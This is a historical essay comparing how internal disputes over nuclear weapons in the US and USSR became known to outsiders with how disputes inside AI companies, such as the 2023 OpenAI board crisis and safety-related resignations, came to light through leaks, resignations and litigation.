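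Outsiders waited more than 24 years to read what the objectors had proposed, until the government declassified almost all of the committee's report in 1974. The report shows that the same advisers had urged the Commission to study producing more nuclear material and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They were hardly opponents of nuclear weapons in general, although Robb's questions could easily give that impression.

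### Malenkov and the end of civilisation

The comparable Soviet argument began in public. On 12 March 1954 Georgi Malenkov, the Soviet premier, said in an election speech that a world war fought with modern weapons would end world civilisation. According to party doctrine, such a war would destroy only capitalism. Anastas Mikoyan, another member of the leadership, kept to that doctrine in a speech the same day. In late April Malenkov gave way and said that a Western attack would lead to the collapse of capitalism.

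A reader of the Western press could follow each step and still miss the dispute. Time's *Facing the Facts* reported in March that "the rulers of Russia" had begun to tell their people the truth about nuclear war. Malenkov was retreating under pressure from the other leaders when he and Nikita Khrushchev both gave warlike speeches in April, but Time called them "synchronized" and interpreted the change as a united leadership revising its message. Jervis thought governments tend to make this kind of error about each other.

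Outsiders could not see that the Soviet Union's leading nuclear physicists had taken Malenkov's side. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok described the physicists' secret paper in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), after the party's archives had begun to open. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb programme, and three colleagues wrote that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible across the globe. They wanted a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. The minister in charge of the programme sent the paper to Khrushchev on 1 April 1954, and also to Malenkov and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov.

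The physicists had written their paper for publication, officially as a reply to President Eisenhower's proposal to share nuclear material for peaceful use. The minister suggested that well-known scientists from outside the weapons programme sign it. Western readers would therefore probably have taken it for propaganda, without knowing that the bomb's designers were behind it. Khrushchev, Molotov or both presumably blocked its publication.

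It is also unclear how much the physicists influenced Malenkov. Their draft mentions an American test that took place in late March, two weeks after his speech. Smirnov and Zubok suggest that he had heard the draft's main points before he spoke. But news of the American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March, which had spread fallout across the Pacific, could also have prompted his speech.

After Malenkov lost the premiership on 8 February 1955, American analysts went back over his speeches. The CIA's *Resignation of Malenkov* (1955), a CAESAR study finished that September, cites an analysis by the agency's broadcast monitors. The monitors thought Malenkov had believed that war was less likely now that both sides had the hydrogen bomb, and that military spending could therefore level off. Nikolai Bulganin, the defence minister, had argued that the danger of surprise attack required stronger forces.

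The analysts made some impressive inferences. An informant's account of the Central Committee's secret resolution against Malenkov listed four kinds of charges, none of them about nuclear war. But the analysts noticed that party journals were calling it "theoretically erroneous" and "politically harmful" to suggest that civilisation might end, and they correctly guessed that the resolution also criticised Malenkov's remark to that effect. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955) records Khrushchev reading the resolution aloud, and the resolution condemned the remark in almost the same words as the journals.

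The analysts also did not treat the leaders' public positions as their private beliefs. Several important Soviet officials privately agreed with Malenkov's "heresy" even after the party rejected it, so the CIA study concluded that the disagreement was of little use for judging where each leader stood. Khrushchev's conduct soon supported this conclusion when, in 1956, a year after helping to remove Malenkov, he had the party drop its doctrine that another world war was inevitable.

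Other Western officials took the winners' statements more literally. In April 1955, *Communist Statements on Atomic Warfare*, a French paper for a NATO working group, correctly contrasted Malenkov's line with Molotov's and suggested that Moscow feared talk of annihilation would discourage communists abroad. A companion paper for the same group predicted that Soviet policy would harden considerably and that Moscow would keep refusing a peace treaty with Austria, which it signed the following month. These officials knew who had won but wrongly assumed that he would follow the policy he had used to win.

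Malenkov's opponents also used the foreign attention against him. At the closed meeting in February, Khrushchev complained that enemies abroad had seized on Malenkov's phrase about the end of civilisation. Truman had told Lilienthal that public excitement left him little choice. In both countries, the leak or speech that made the dispute visible seems to have weakened the more cautious side.

### What a censor lets through

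Soviet scientists sometimes published warnings about nuclear weapons, but their chances of doing so depended on whether the leader already agreed. In 1958 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote two articles on the dangers of testing in the atmosphere, one for a scientific journal and one for general readers. He estimated in the journal article that each megaton exploded might eventually cause about 10,000 deaths. Khrushchev, who had just announced a halt to Soviet tests, personally approved both articles. Soviet magazines sold abroad carried the one for general readers in several languages.

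In July 1961 Khrushchev decided to resume testing. Sakharov passed him a note saying that this would damage disarmament talks and start a new round of the arms race. Khrushchev put the note in his breast pocket, invited everyone to dinner and told the guests that scientists should leave foreign policy to the specialists. Sakharov published this account in The New York Review of Books in 1974. A foreigner who had read only the Soviet press would have seen his objections to testing in 1958, when they matched official policy, but not his 1961 objection to the decision to resume it.

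Spies could get around Soviet censorship. In 1961 and 1962 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, gave the CIA and its British counterpart articles from a top-secret edition of the journal *Military Thought*. According to William Burr, also writing in the Wilson Center's bulletin, the articles show Soviet officers arguing, sometimes bitterly, over how far strategy should depend on nuclear weapons and whether large conventional forces still had a role. The CIA could read some of these arguments while they were still going on. But American analysts at first refused to use Penkovsky's information in their estimate of Soviet missile forces, because they knew nothing about its source.

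In 1980 three scholars finished a history of the arms race for the Pentagon, using highly classified American files. They could describe American decisions in detail, but Burr notes that they had to rely on "speculation and inference" for the Soviet side.

### Missile defence

By the mid-1960s both countries were developing missiles to shoot down other missiles. Critics argued that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more offensive missiles, leaving both poorer and no safer. Supporters replied that a government should protect its people if it can, and that even an imperfect defence would save lives.

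Americans argued about missile defence mostly in public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted a missile defence, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who didn't, both told Congress their views. In a speech on 18 September 1967, McNamara explained why a defence against Soviet missiles would be futile, then announced a small one against China. Many listeners guessed that the smaller system was a political compromise. In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin set out the technical objections in *Scientific American*, the magazine that the Atomic Energy Commission had censored in 1950.

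President Nixon announced a revised system called Safeguard in March 1969, and scientists testified against each other in Congress for months. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith to stop spending on Safeguard. Vice President Agnew voted against it, and it failed. A milder amendment, which would have allowed research but not deployment, lost by 51 votes to 49.

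Anyone with a newspaper could therefore tell how many senators were on each side to within a vote or two, but this was less helpful for predicting policy. Supporters of Safeguard won, yet in May 1972 Nixon signed a treaty limiting each country to two missile defence sites. His officials had wanted the system partly to bargain with, and outsiders could not tell from the Senate's vote how much that motive mattered.

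Outsiders knew that the Soviet Union was building a missile defence because American satellites could photograph the launchers around Moscow, but they saw much less of any disagreement about it. In February 1967 some Soviet generals claimed that their defences would stop attacking missiles, while Marshal Vasily Chuikov admitted that nothing could yet guarantee this. The difference might have reflected a real dispute, but Chuikov ran civil defence, which gave him another reason to say that some missiles would get through. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected McNamara's case for limiting defences.

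A month later Sakharov sent the Soviet leadership a secret memorandum arguing the opposite case. According to the American Institute of Physics history *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*, he advised accepting an American proposal for a moratorium on missile defences, because a race between defensive and offensive weapons would undermine the balance that kept the peace. A letter reproduced in the Sakharov Foundation's *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense* describes the one exception he would have allowed, a limited defence against one or a few missiles from an outlaw regime. This was close to what McNamara announced that September.

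Sakharov also asked to publish an article on the subject. He hoped it would help Western scientists "curb their 'hawks'", as he believed they had done before the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet leaders told him the manuscript was unsuitable for publication.

In May 1968 Sakharov finished an essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom that circulated in typed copies. The writer Andrei Amalrik gave one to a Dutch correspondent. Sakharov recalled in memoir extracts, printed in Time as *Sakharov*, that he heard on foreign radio on 10 July that the newspaper *Het Parool* had published the essay four days earlier. The *New York Times* printed it on 22 July, and Soviet officials kept him out of the weapons laboratory from then on.

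Readers abroad could not tell how many of Sakharov's colleagues agreed with his essay. Yuli Khariton, the laboratory's scientific head, had called its content awful.

The essay also appeared too late to warn anyone of a change in Soviet policy. On 27 June, nine days before *Het Parool* published it, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on missile defences. Outsiders therefore learned of the change before they learned that a leading weapons designer had argued for it. They still knew very little about what officials and generals had said to each other during the year in between.

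### Meetings between scientists

Some Americans got an earlier view of Soviet thinking by talking to Soviet scientists. Scientists from both blocs met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, and a smaller Soviet-American group began meeting in the 1960s. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces their influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999).

At a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defences. Most of the Soviet participants were unconvinced, since they found it strange to object to a purely defensive weapon. The Americans kept raising the subject, and in Moscow in December 1967, six months before Gromyko's announcement, they found leading Soviet scientists much more receptive. An American who knew of these conversations had a reason to doubt that Kosygin's answer at Glassboro was final.

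Evangelista mainly studies how the meetings changed Soviet policy. He argues that foreigners found it hard to get new ideas into the closed, centralised Soviet government, but that once its leaders accepted an idea, few people could obstruct it. American scientists could easily get a hearing at home but had to defeat many organised opponents. In explaining the change in Soviet policy, others give more weight to the cost and poor performance of the Soviet system, or to Moscow's fear that the United States would build a better one. These explanations are compatible, and the meetings could have been informative even if they changed few minds.

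The meetings gave Americans a biased view of the Soviet dispute, though. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend, so Americans met people whom the state trusted. Those scientists might have been giving their own views or testing a position for the government. Sakharov could not attend because he worked at a secret weapons laboratory. The Americans also met few of the officers who wanted missile defences, so they could see that the scientists' opinions were changing but had little idea how much influence the officers had.

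### When Americans kept dissent secret

In 1945 the United States hid a nuclear dispute as thoroughly as the Soviet Union later did, even though it had the same constitution and a free press. On 11 June a committee of scientists at the atomic bomb project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The Franck Report warned that such an attack would lead to an arms race, and recommended first showing the bomb to other countries in an uninhabited place. On 17 July, the day after the first test, the physicist Leo Szilard completed a petition to Truman with 70 signatures. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility.

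The laboratory's managers even measured the strength of each side. They polled 150 of the Chicago scientists that July:

| Choice offered | Share |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way best brings a quick surrender | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States, with Japanese observers | 26% |
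| Do not use it in the war, but demonstrate it publicly | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it | 2% |

Even with these figures, the balance of opinion is uncertain, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean destroying a base, a city or very little. Those who chose it could have been for or against an attack like the one on Hiroshima.

Truman probably never saw the petition, because army officials held on to it. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the army classified it. The Franck Report came out with some cuts in May 1946, the poll in 1948 and the petition in 1961. During the war, Soviet intelligence obtained a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Moscow could therefore learn how the weapon worked while the American public did not know that it existed or that scientists had objected to using it.

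The table scores what outsiders knew before each decision. For the Soviet officers' debate, "outsiders" means a few Western intelligence analysts.

| Dispute | Existence | Subject | Strength | In time to act | When fuller evidence came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the atomic bomb, US, 1945 | No | No | No | No | 1946 to 1961 |
| Hydrogen bomb, US, 1949–50 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | 1954 and 1974 |
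| Survival of civilisation, USSR, 1954–55 | Partly | Partly | No | No | 1990s |
| Officers' debate on nuclear strategy, USSR, 1961–62 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 1992 onwards |
| Missile defence, US, 1967–69 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the Senate | Yes | Mostly public at the time |
| Missile defence, USSR, 1967–68 | Partly | Partly | No | No | From July 1968 |

American disputes became much easier to see between 1945 and 1969, but Soviet ones didn't. One likely reason is that by 1969 the weapon was no secret, so critics could discuss it without breaking the law. Another is that Safeguard needed money from a Congress that was willing to argue about it, whereas in 1945 only a few legislators knew what the atomic project was for. The war had also made officials and scientists more willing to accept secrecy. Three American cases are too few to tell which of these mattered most, but a free press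 was clearly not enough to make disputes visible. A monitor watching an open country should therefore check whether the subject is secret and whether decisions about it need approval from outside the executive.

### What Moscow made of American arguments

Little is known about how Soviet leaders interpreted these disputes, because many of the relevant files remain closed. They seem to have paid more attention to Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb than to the argument before it. Soviet scientists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948, and the Soviet government ordered them to build one on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. At a secret party meeting in July 1953, Avraami Zavenyagin, a senior official of the programme, recalled that the Americans had begun work "at Truman's order" and that the Soviet Union had taken it up too.

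Learning of the advisers' objections might not have changed Soviet plans much. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that if the Americans had given up the hydrogen bomb, Stalin's government would have seen this as a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead either way. This is one man's later judgment, but he was working on the Soviet bomb at the time. It counts against Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which depended on Moscow believing an American promise.

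Some Soviet leaders saw Western disagreements mainly as something to exploit. In June 1957, shortly before losing his fight with Khrushchev, Molotov told the Central Committee that Moscow should "broaden every fissure, every dissent and contradiction in the imperialist camp". He probably meant quarrels between Western governments as much as quarrels within them.

Khrushchev's side was somewhat more willing to distinguish between Americans. By 1960 he was contrasting "sober-minded" Western leaders with warmongers. In a 1969 study of Soviet writing on international relations, the political scientist William Zimmerman found that specialists who had once described the American government as a tool of Wall Street had begun to draw similar distinctions. Published articles show what the party allowed people to write, so they are weaker evidence of what its leaders believed.

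Sakharov's blocked article of 1967 is the clearest sign that someone inside the Soviet system had followed the American argument over missile defence and wanted to use it to reduce the danger of war. Sakharov knew that American scientists were divided and thought that a Soviet article could help those who opposed missile defence. Party officials refused to print it, which left those scientists without a Soviet ally they could quote in public.

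## Which disputes inside AI companies have come out, by what route and how late?

Historians can check what the West believed about the Kremlin against files that Moscow later opened. AI companies don't have to open their files, and most of their known disputes are less than ten years old. But their staff can resign, publish essays and talk to reporters at much less risk than Sakharov faced. In one dispute, a lawsuit has also produced sworn testimony, which readers can compare with the first press reports.

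The table lists twelve of the better-documented disputes. Each starting date is the earliest there is evidence for, so some disputes probably began earlier.

| Dispute | Began | Outsiders learned | Route | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: military use of AI | By September 2017 | March 2018 | Leaks and a staff letter | How many staff supported the contract |
| Google: Timnit Gebru's paper | November 2020 | December 2020 | Gebru's open statement | Why managers objected so strongly |
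| OpenAI: Dario Amodei's demands | By 2020 | Departures in 2020–21, demands in 2025 | Resignations, then a lawsuit | Amodei's exact conditions |
| OpenAI: Sam Altman's honesty | By late 2022 | November 2023 | Board's announcement | Full findings of the later inquiry |
| Meta: training on pirated books | By 2023 | January 2025 | Lawsuit | How many staff objected |
| OpenAI: resources for safety research | Some months before May 2024 | May 2024 | Resignation with a statement | How much computing power the team got |
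| OpenAI: economic research | By September 2025 | December 2025 | Leaked messages | Which findings the company held back, if any |
| OpenAI: adult content | By January 2026 | February 2026 | Press report | Why OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister |
| OpenAI: advertising | By February 2026 | February 2026 | Resignation essay | How many colleagues agreed with Zoë Hitzig |
| Anthropic: living up to its values | Unknown | February 2026 | Resignation letter | Which decisions Mrinank Sharma meant |
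| OpenAI: Pentagon contract | By early March 2026 | March 2026 | Resignation with a statement | How many managers shared Caitlin Kalinowski's doubts |
| OpenAI: pace of releases | By October 2026 | October 2026 | Resignation essay | Which releases David Robinson wanted to delay |

### Two early cases at Google

In September 2017 Google agreed to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI as part of Project Maven. In emails that month, which reached the press the following year, executives discussed how to keep AI out of the publicity. In March 2018 reporters learned that employees were angry about the contract. Thousands signed a letter against it, about a dozen resigned, and in June Google said it would not renew it. Outsiders knew what the dispute was about, and had some idea how many employees objected, before Google made its final decision.

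Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, disagreed with managers in November 2020 when they wanted her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper had ignored relevant research. The public heard both accounts within days, about two weeks after the dispute began, partly because Gebru was already well known and could reach a large audience herself. This was too late for anyone to influence how Google treated the paper.

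### The first week of the OpenAI crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit business, which the nonprofit's board controlled. On 17 November 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The four directors who removed him were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

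The Information soon reported that OpenAI employees had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. It had a transcript of a staff meeting held after Altman's dismissal, at which at least two people asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". Some employees took the question to mean that Sutskever thought Altman was selling products too quickly. The arguments about safety were real, and readers could easily assume that they had caused the dismissal.

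The first useful correction came three days after the dismissal from Emmett Shear, the board's new interim chief executive. Shear (2023) had checked the directors' reasons before taking the job. He wrote that they had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was completely different, but he did not say what it was. Shear had been in the job for hours and was relying on what the directors told him, but later evidence mostly supports him.

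Speculation continued after his post. Later that week, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a letter in which several researchers warned the board of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Its two sources called the letter a key development. In a fuller version of the article, Reuters added that the letter was one item in a longer list of grievances and that its reporters had been unable to see a copy. Six months later Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors. Researchers may well have written such a letter, but no later account gives it an important role in the decision.

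More than 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest backer, unless Altman returned. He was back within five days. Outsiders learned how many had signed, but the number exaggerated Altman's personal support, since Sutskever, who had helped to remove him, also signed. Sutskever later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

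### What reporters and investigators added

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, less than four months after the crisis. WilmerHale found that the old board acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

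The summary outlined what the dispute was about but gave no examples of what Altman had allegedly done. OODA Loop (2024) reported that OpenAI did not publish the full report. The board that commissioned the review also chose what to release, and it had just declared its full confidence in Altman, so outsiders had to take its account largely on trust.

Toner gave her first long public account in May 2024, six months after the dismissal. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) describes an interview in which she accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and sometimes lying to it. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had lied to other directors to try to remove her after she published a paper comparing OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. Toner had lost her board seat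 in the dispute, so she had reason to justify her actions.

Ten months later, Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* explained why the directors had said so little at the time. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises her findings. Much of the board's evidence had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the directors had just made interim chief executive. They kept quiet largely to protect her as a source, and many people took their silence as a sign of a weak case. But the directors did not explain the dismissal even to Murati, and she soon turned against them.

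Hagey also reported specific accusations against Altman. One was that he told the board a joint safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4, when Toner found that it had approved only one. Another was that he told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board, which McCauley had never said. These accusations complicate the finding that the dispute was not about safety. The directors' complaint was that they could not believe Altman, but they thought he had misrepresented safety checks, among other things. A regulator who read only WilmerHale's summary would have had no reason to ask about those checks.

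In June 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that several then-executives, including Murati and Sutskever, had reportedly questioned whether Altman was suitable for the job. By then, the public knew that the doubts extended beyond the board.

### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. His claim concerned money and corporate structure, but a magistrate judge ruled that Altman's dismissal was relevant. Lawyers could therefore question Sutskever about it under oath on 1 October 2025. The press was covering his testimony by 2 November, when *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) described it as the closest anyone had come to the truth about the crisis.

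According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the independent directors had asked Sutskever to collect evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

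Sutskever also testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly to Altman, which happened after several left the board in quick succession. Outsiders therefore learned of the dispute at least a year after it began, and only because one side acted.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, exposed weaknesses in the memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the people involved. He had written that Altman was pushed out of the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. The memo also accused Altman of misreporting a lawyer's opinion on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review. Sutskever had not asked that lawyer, and he admitted he did not know whether the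 model had been reviewed. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

If the memo had leaked in November 2023, outsiders would have known what the directors had been told, but not how much of it was true. Cross-examination helps establish that because, unlike in most press interviews, the witness has to answer someone who wants to find mistakes.

Eddy also read Sutskever two passages from Hagey's article. Sutskever confirmed that he had waited for a more favourable board, but corrected the claim that he had expected employees to cheer, saying he had not thought they would "feel strongly either way". In this very small test, Hagey was right about Sutskever's strategy and somewhat wrong about his state of mind. Sutskever's answer about employees also suggests that nobody knew beforehand how strong each side was. He sat on the board and had worked at the company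 since its early days, yet he did not foresee that most of the staff would threaten to leave, so outsiders could hardly have predicted it.

Some early leaks proved accurate. In November 2023, news outlets reported that OpenAI's board had discussed a merger with Anthropic days earlier. Sutskever confirmed this nearly two years later and added that he had been very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He did not know which company had approached the other.

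The deposition also revealed details of an older dispute. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Outsiders knew that they had disagreed with OpenAI's direction. They learned from Sutskever's memo that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever admitted that he did not know exactly what the conditions were, and Amodei might describe them quite differently. This partial account came out about five years after Amodei left.

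Legal discovery is thorough only where lawyers know what to ask for. Musk's lawyers complained that they had not received a second memo Sutskever had written, about Brockman, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never requested it. The public transcript also omits long stretches, including everything between pages 169 and 300.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken to more than 100 people, published extracts from the memos in *The New Yorker*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) mentions documents compiled by both Sutskever and Amodei. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found no single "smoking gun", only many small incidents. This may be why the dispute was so hard to report accurately at the time, since dozens of contradictory conversations make a weaker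 headline than a secret discovery.

They also described an earlier dispute that had stayed almost entirely private. Leaders had considered offering advanced AI to competing governments, including China and Russia, and some employees threatened to resign over it. OpenAI dropped the idea and says it was only one of many under discussion. The threats may not have been the reason, but the objectors got what they wanted and so, as Hirschman's account implies, had no reason to go public.

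The trial began that spring. Jurors saw recorded testimony in which Murati said that Altman told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever testified in person on 11 May and said he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). In his deposition, he had said only that he had been considering Altman's removal for that long.

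Altman denied the accusations the next day, saying that there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after about two hours because he had sued too late. The jury did not decide who was right, but the testimony was already public by the time it ruled. The case then went to appeal, Bloomberg Law reported.

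| Date | Route | Time since the dismissal | What outsiders learned | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Board's announcement | None | Directors did not trust Altman | Accurate but vague |
| Same week | Unnamed insiders | Days | Staff disagreed about safety | True, but misleading about the cause |
| 20 November 2023 | Shear's post | 3 days | Safety was not the specific reason | Mostly supported |
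| March 2024 | Summary of WilmerHale's review | Under 4 months | Trust had broken down | Supported, but without examples |
| May 2024 | Toner's interview | 6 months | Her examples of dishonesty | Altman disputes the accusation |
| March 2025 | Hagey's investigation | 16 months | Murati's role and the board's evidence | Mostly confirmed where Sutskever was asked |
| November 2025 | Deposition | Almost 2 years | The memo, its sources and the merger talks | Sworn, but partly hearsay |
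| April 2026 | *New Yorker* investigation | Almost 29 months | Extracts from the memos | No single decisive incident |
| May 2026 | Trial | 30 months | Both sides' testimony | The jury did not rule on it |

### Jan Leike and the safety researchers

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as joint head of OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

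Leike's resignation is one of the most informative on the list because he said his team had lacked computing power, a claim that someone with authority could check by asking for the company's allocation records. Altman and Brockman replied the next day that safety work had to keep improving and that they would accept delays in releasing a model that was not yet safe enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. They did not say how much computing power the team had received.

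Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, left in the same week. When a lawyer asked him in 2025 why he had left, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Many people had taken his departure as another protest, because he had tried to remove Altman six months before it. He may have been understating his unhappiness, since he still owned shares in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Still, a monitor who counted both departures as protests over safety might have been wrong about Sutskever's.

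Axios suggested that the resignations might reflect a wider divide at OpenAI, but thought it at least as likely that they were "the last gasp of dissent". Evidence from later that year partly supports both interpretations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained. He thought that those who had left were "individually giving up" rather than acting together. Under OpenAI's exit contracts, leavers who criticised the company could lose their shares, which helped keep most of them quiet.

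In October Miles Brundage, who advised on OpenAI's readiness for advanced AI, also left and said the company was breaking up his team. Fortune (2024) reported that Murati had often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and commercial staff. Its sources said employees had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which was released the week Leike resigned. Outsiders therefore learned of the dispute over this release after users already had the product.

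### A quarrel over economic research

Tom Cunningham, one of the OpenAI economists who study how AI affects work, left in September 2025. He described a tension, in a parting message to colleagues, between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* revealed the message about three months later, using four unnamed sources. At least two economists had left, partly because the company seemed to have become reluctant to publish unwelcome findings.

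WIRED also obtained the reply from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who told staff that the company had to act as a responsible leader and build solutions as well as point out problems. Both sides wrote for colleagues and did not know that outsiders would read the exchange, so it is better evidence of what the dispute was about than most public statements. Outsiders can tell little about how much support each side had, because they don't know what the remaining economists thought.

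eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* gives much the same account but relies on WIRED's sources, so a monitor could easily overcount the evidence.

### Resignations and a dismissal in 2026

Three disputes became public in about a week in February 2026. In one, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in the *New York Times*. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and she feared that advertising would give the company a reason to influence them in ways that nobody understood. OpenAI had earlier said that it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue, but it did not answer a request for comment for Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. The company had already announced its advertising plans, so Hitzig could explain her objection without revealing a secret.

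Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, was much less specific. In his resignation letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to act on one's values. Scripps News took this as a hint of tension between the company's principles and its decisions. The letter barely passes the existence test and fails the other three. Sharma did not name a decision he opposed, so outsiders could not tell whether he had lost an argument, become disillusioned with the whole industry or simply wanted a different life.

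The same week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president responsible for product policy, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. It had accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called absolutely false. OpenAI's denial casts little doubt on the dispute over the product, because she could have opposed adult mode and been dismissed for another reason. That dispute became public before the planned launch, early enough for regulators and parents' groups to respond.

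In late February the US government barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon. Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's position while privately negotiating for the contract.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons acting without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received. OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Outsiders heard her objection within about a week of OpenAI signing the deal, much sooner than in most of these cases.

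David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major releases, resigned in early October. In *The Atlantic* he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. Robinson's complaint resembled Leike's, although he did different work and stayed more than two years longer. This makes it more likely that the company had a lasting disagreement over speed, not just one unhappy team. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) notes that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a few weeks earlier with a similar warning about both companies.

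Press reports sometimes overstated Robinson's position. Kommersant's headline, *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, calls him the head of OpenAI's safety department, although his role was to lead the writing of its safety reports. Readers who believed the headline would have thought the objectors had a more powerful ally than they did. The same article mentions three other researchers OpenAI had dismissed for allegedly passing confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

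### How the routes compare

| Route | Delay in these cases | Subject | Strength of each side | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | Same day | Usually vague | Rarely given | The company chooses the wording |
| Unnamed insiders | Days | Often right that staff disagree, less reliable about why | Poor | Sources may know only part of the story |
| Leaked messages | About three months | Good | Poor | Someone chooses which messages to leak |
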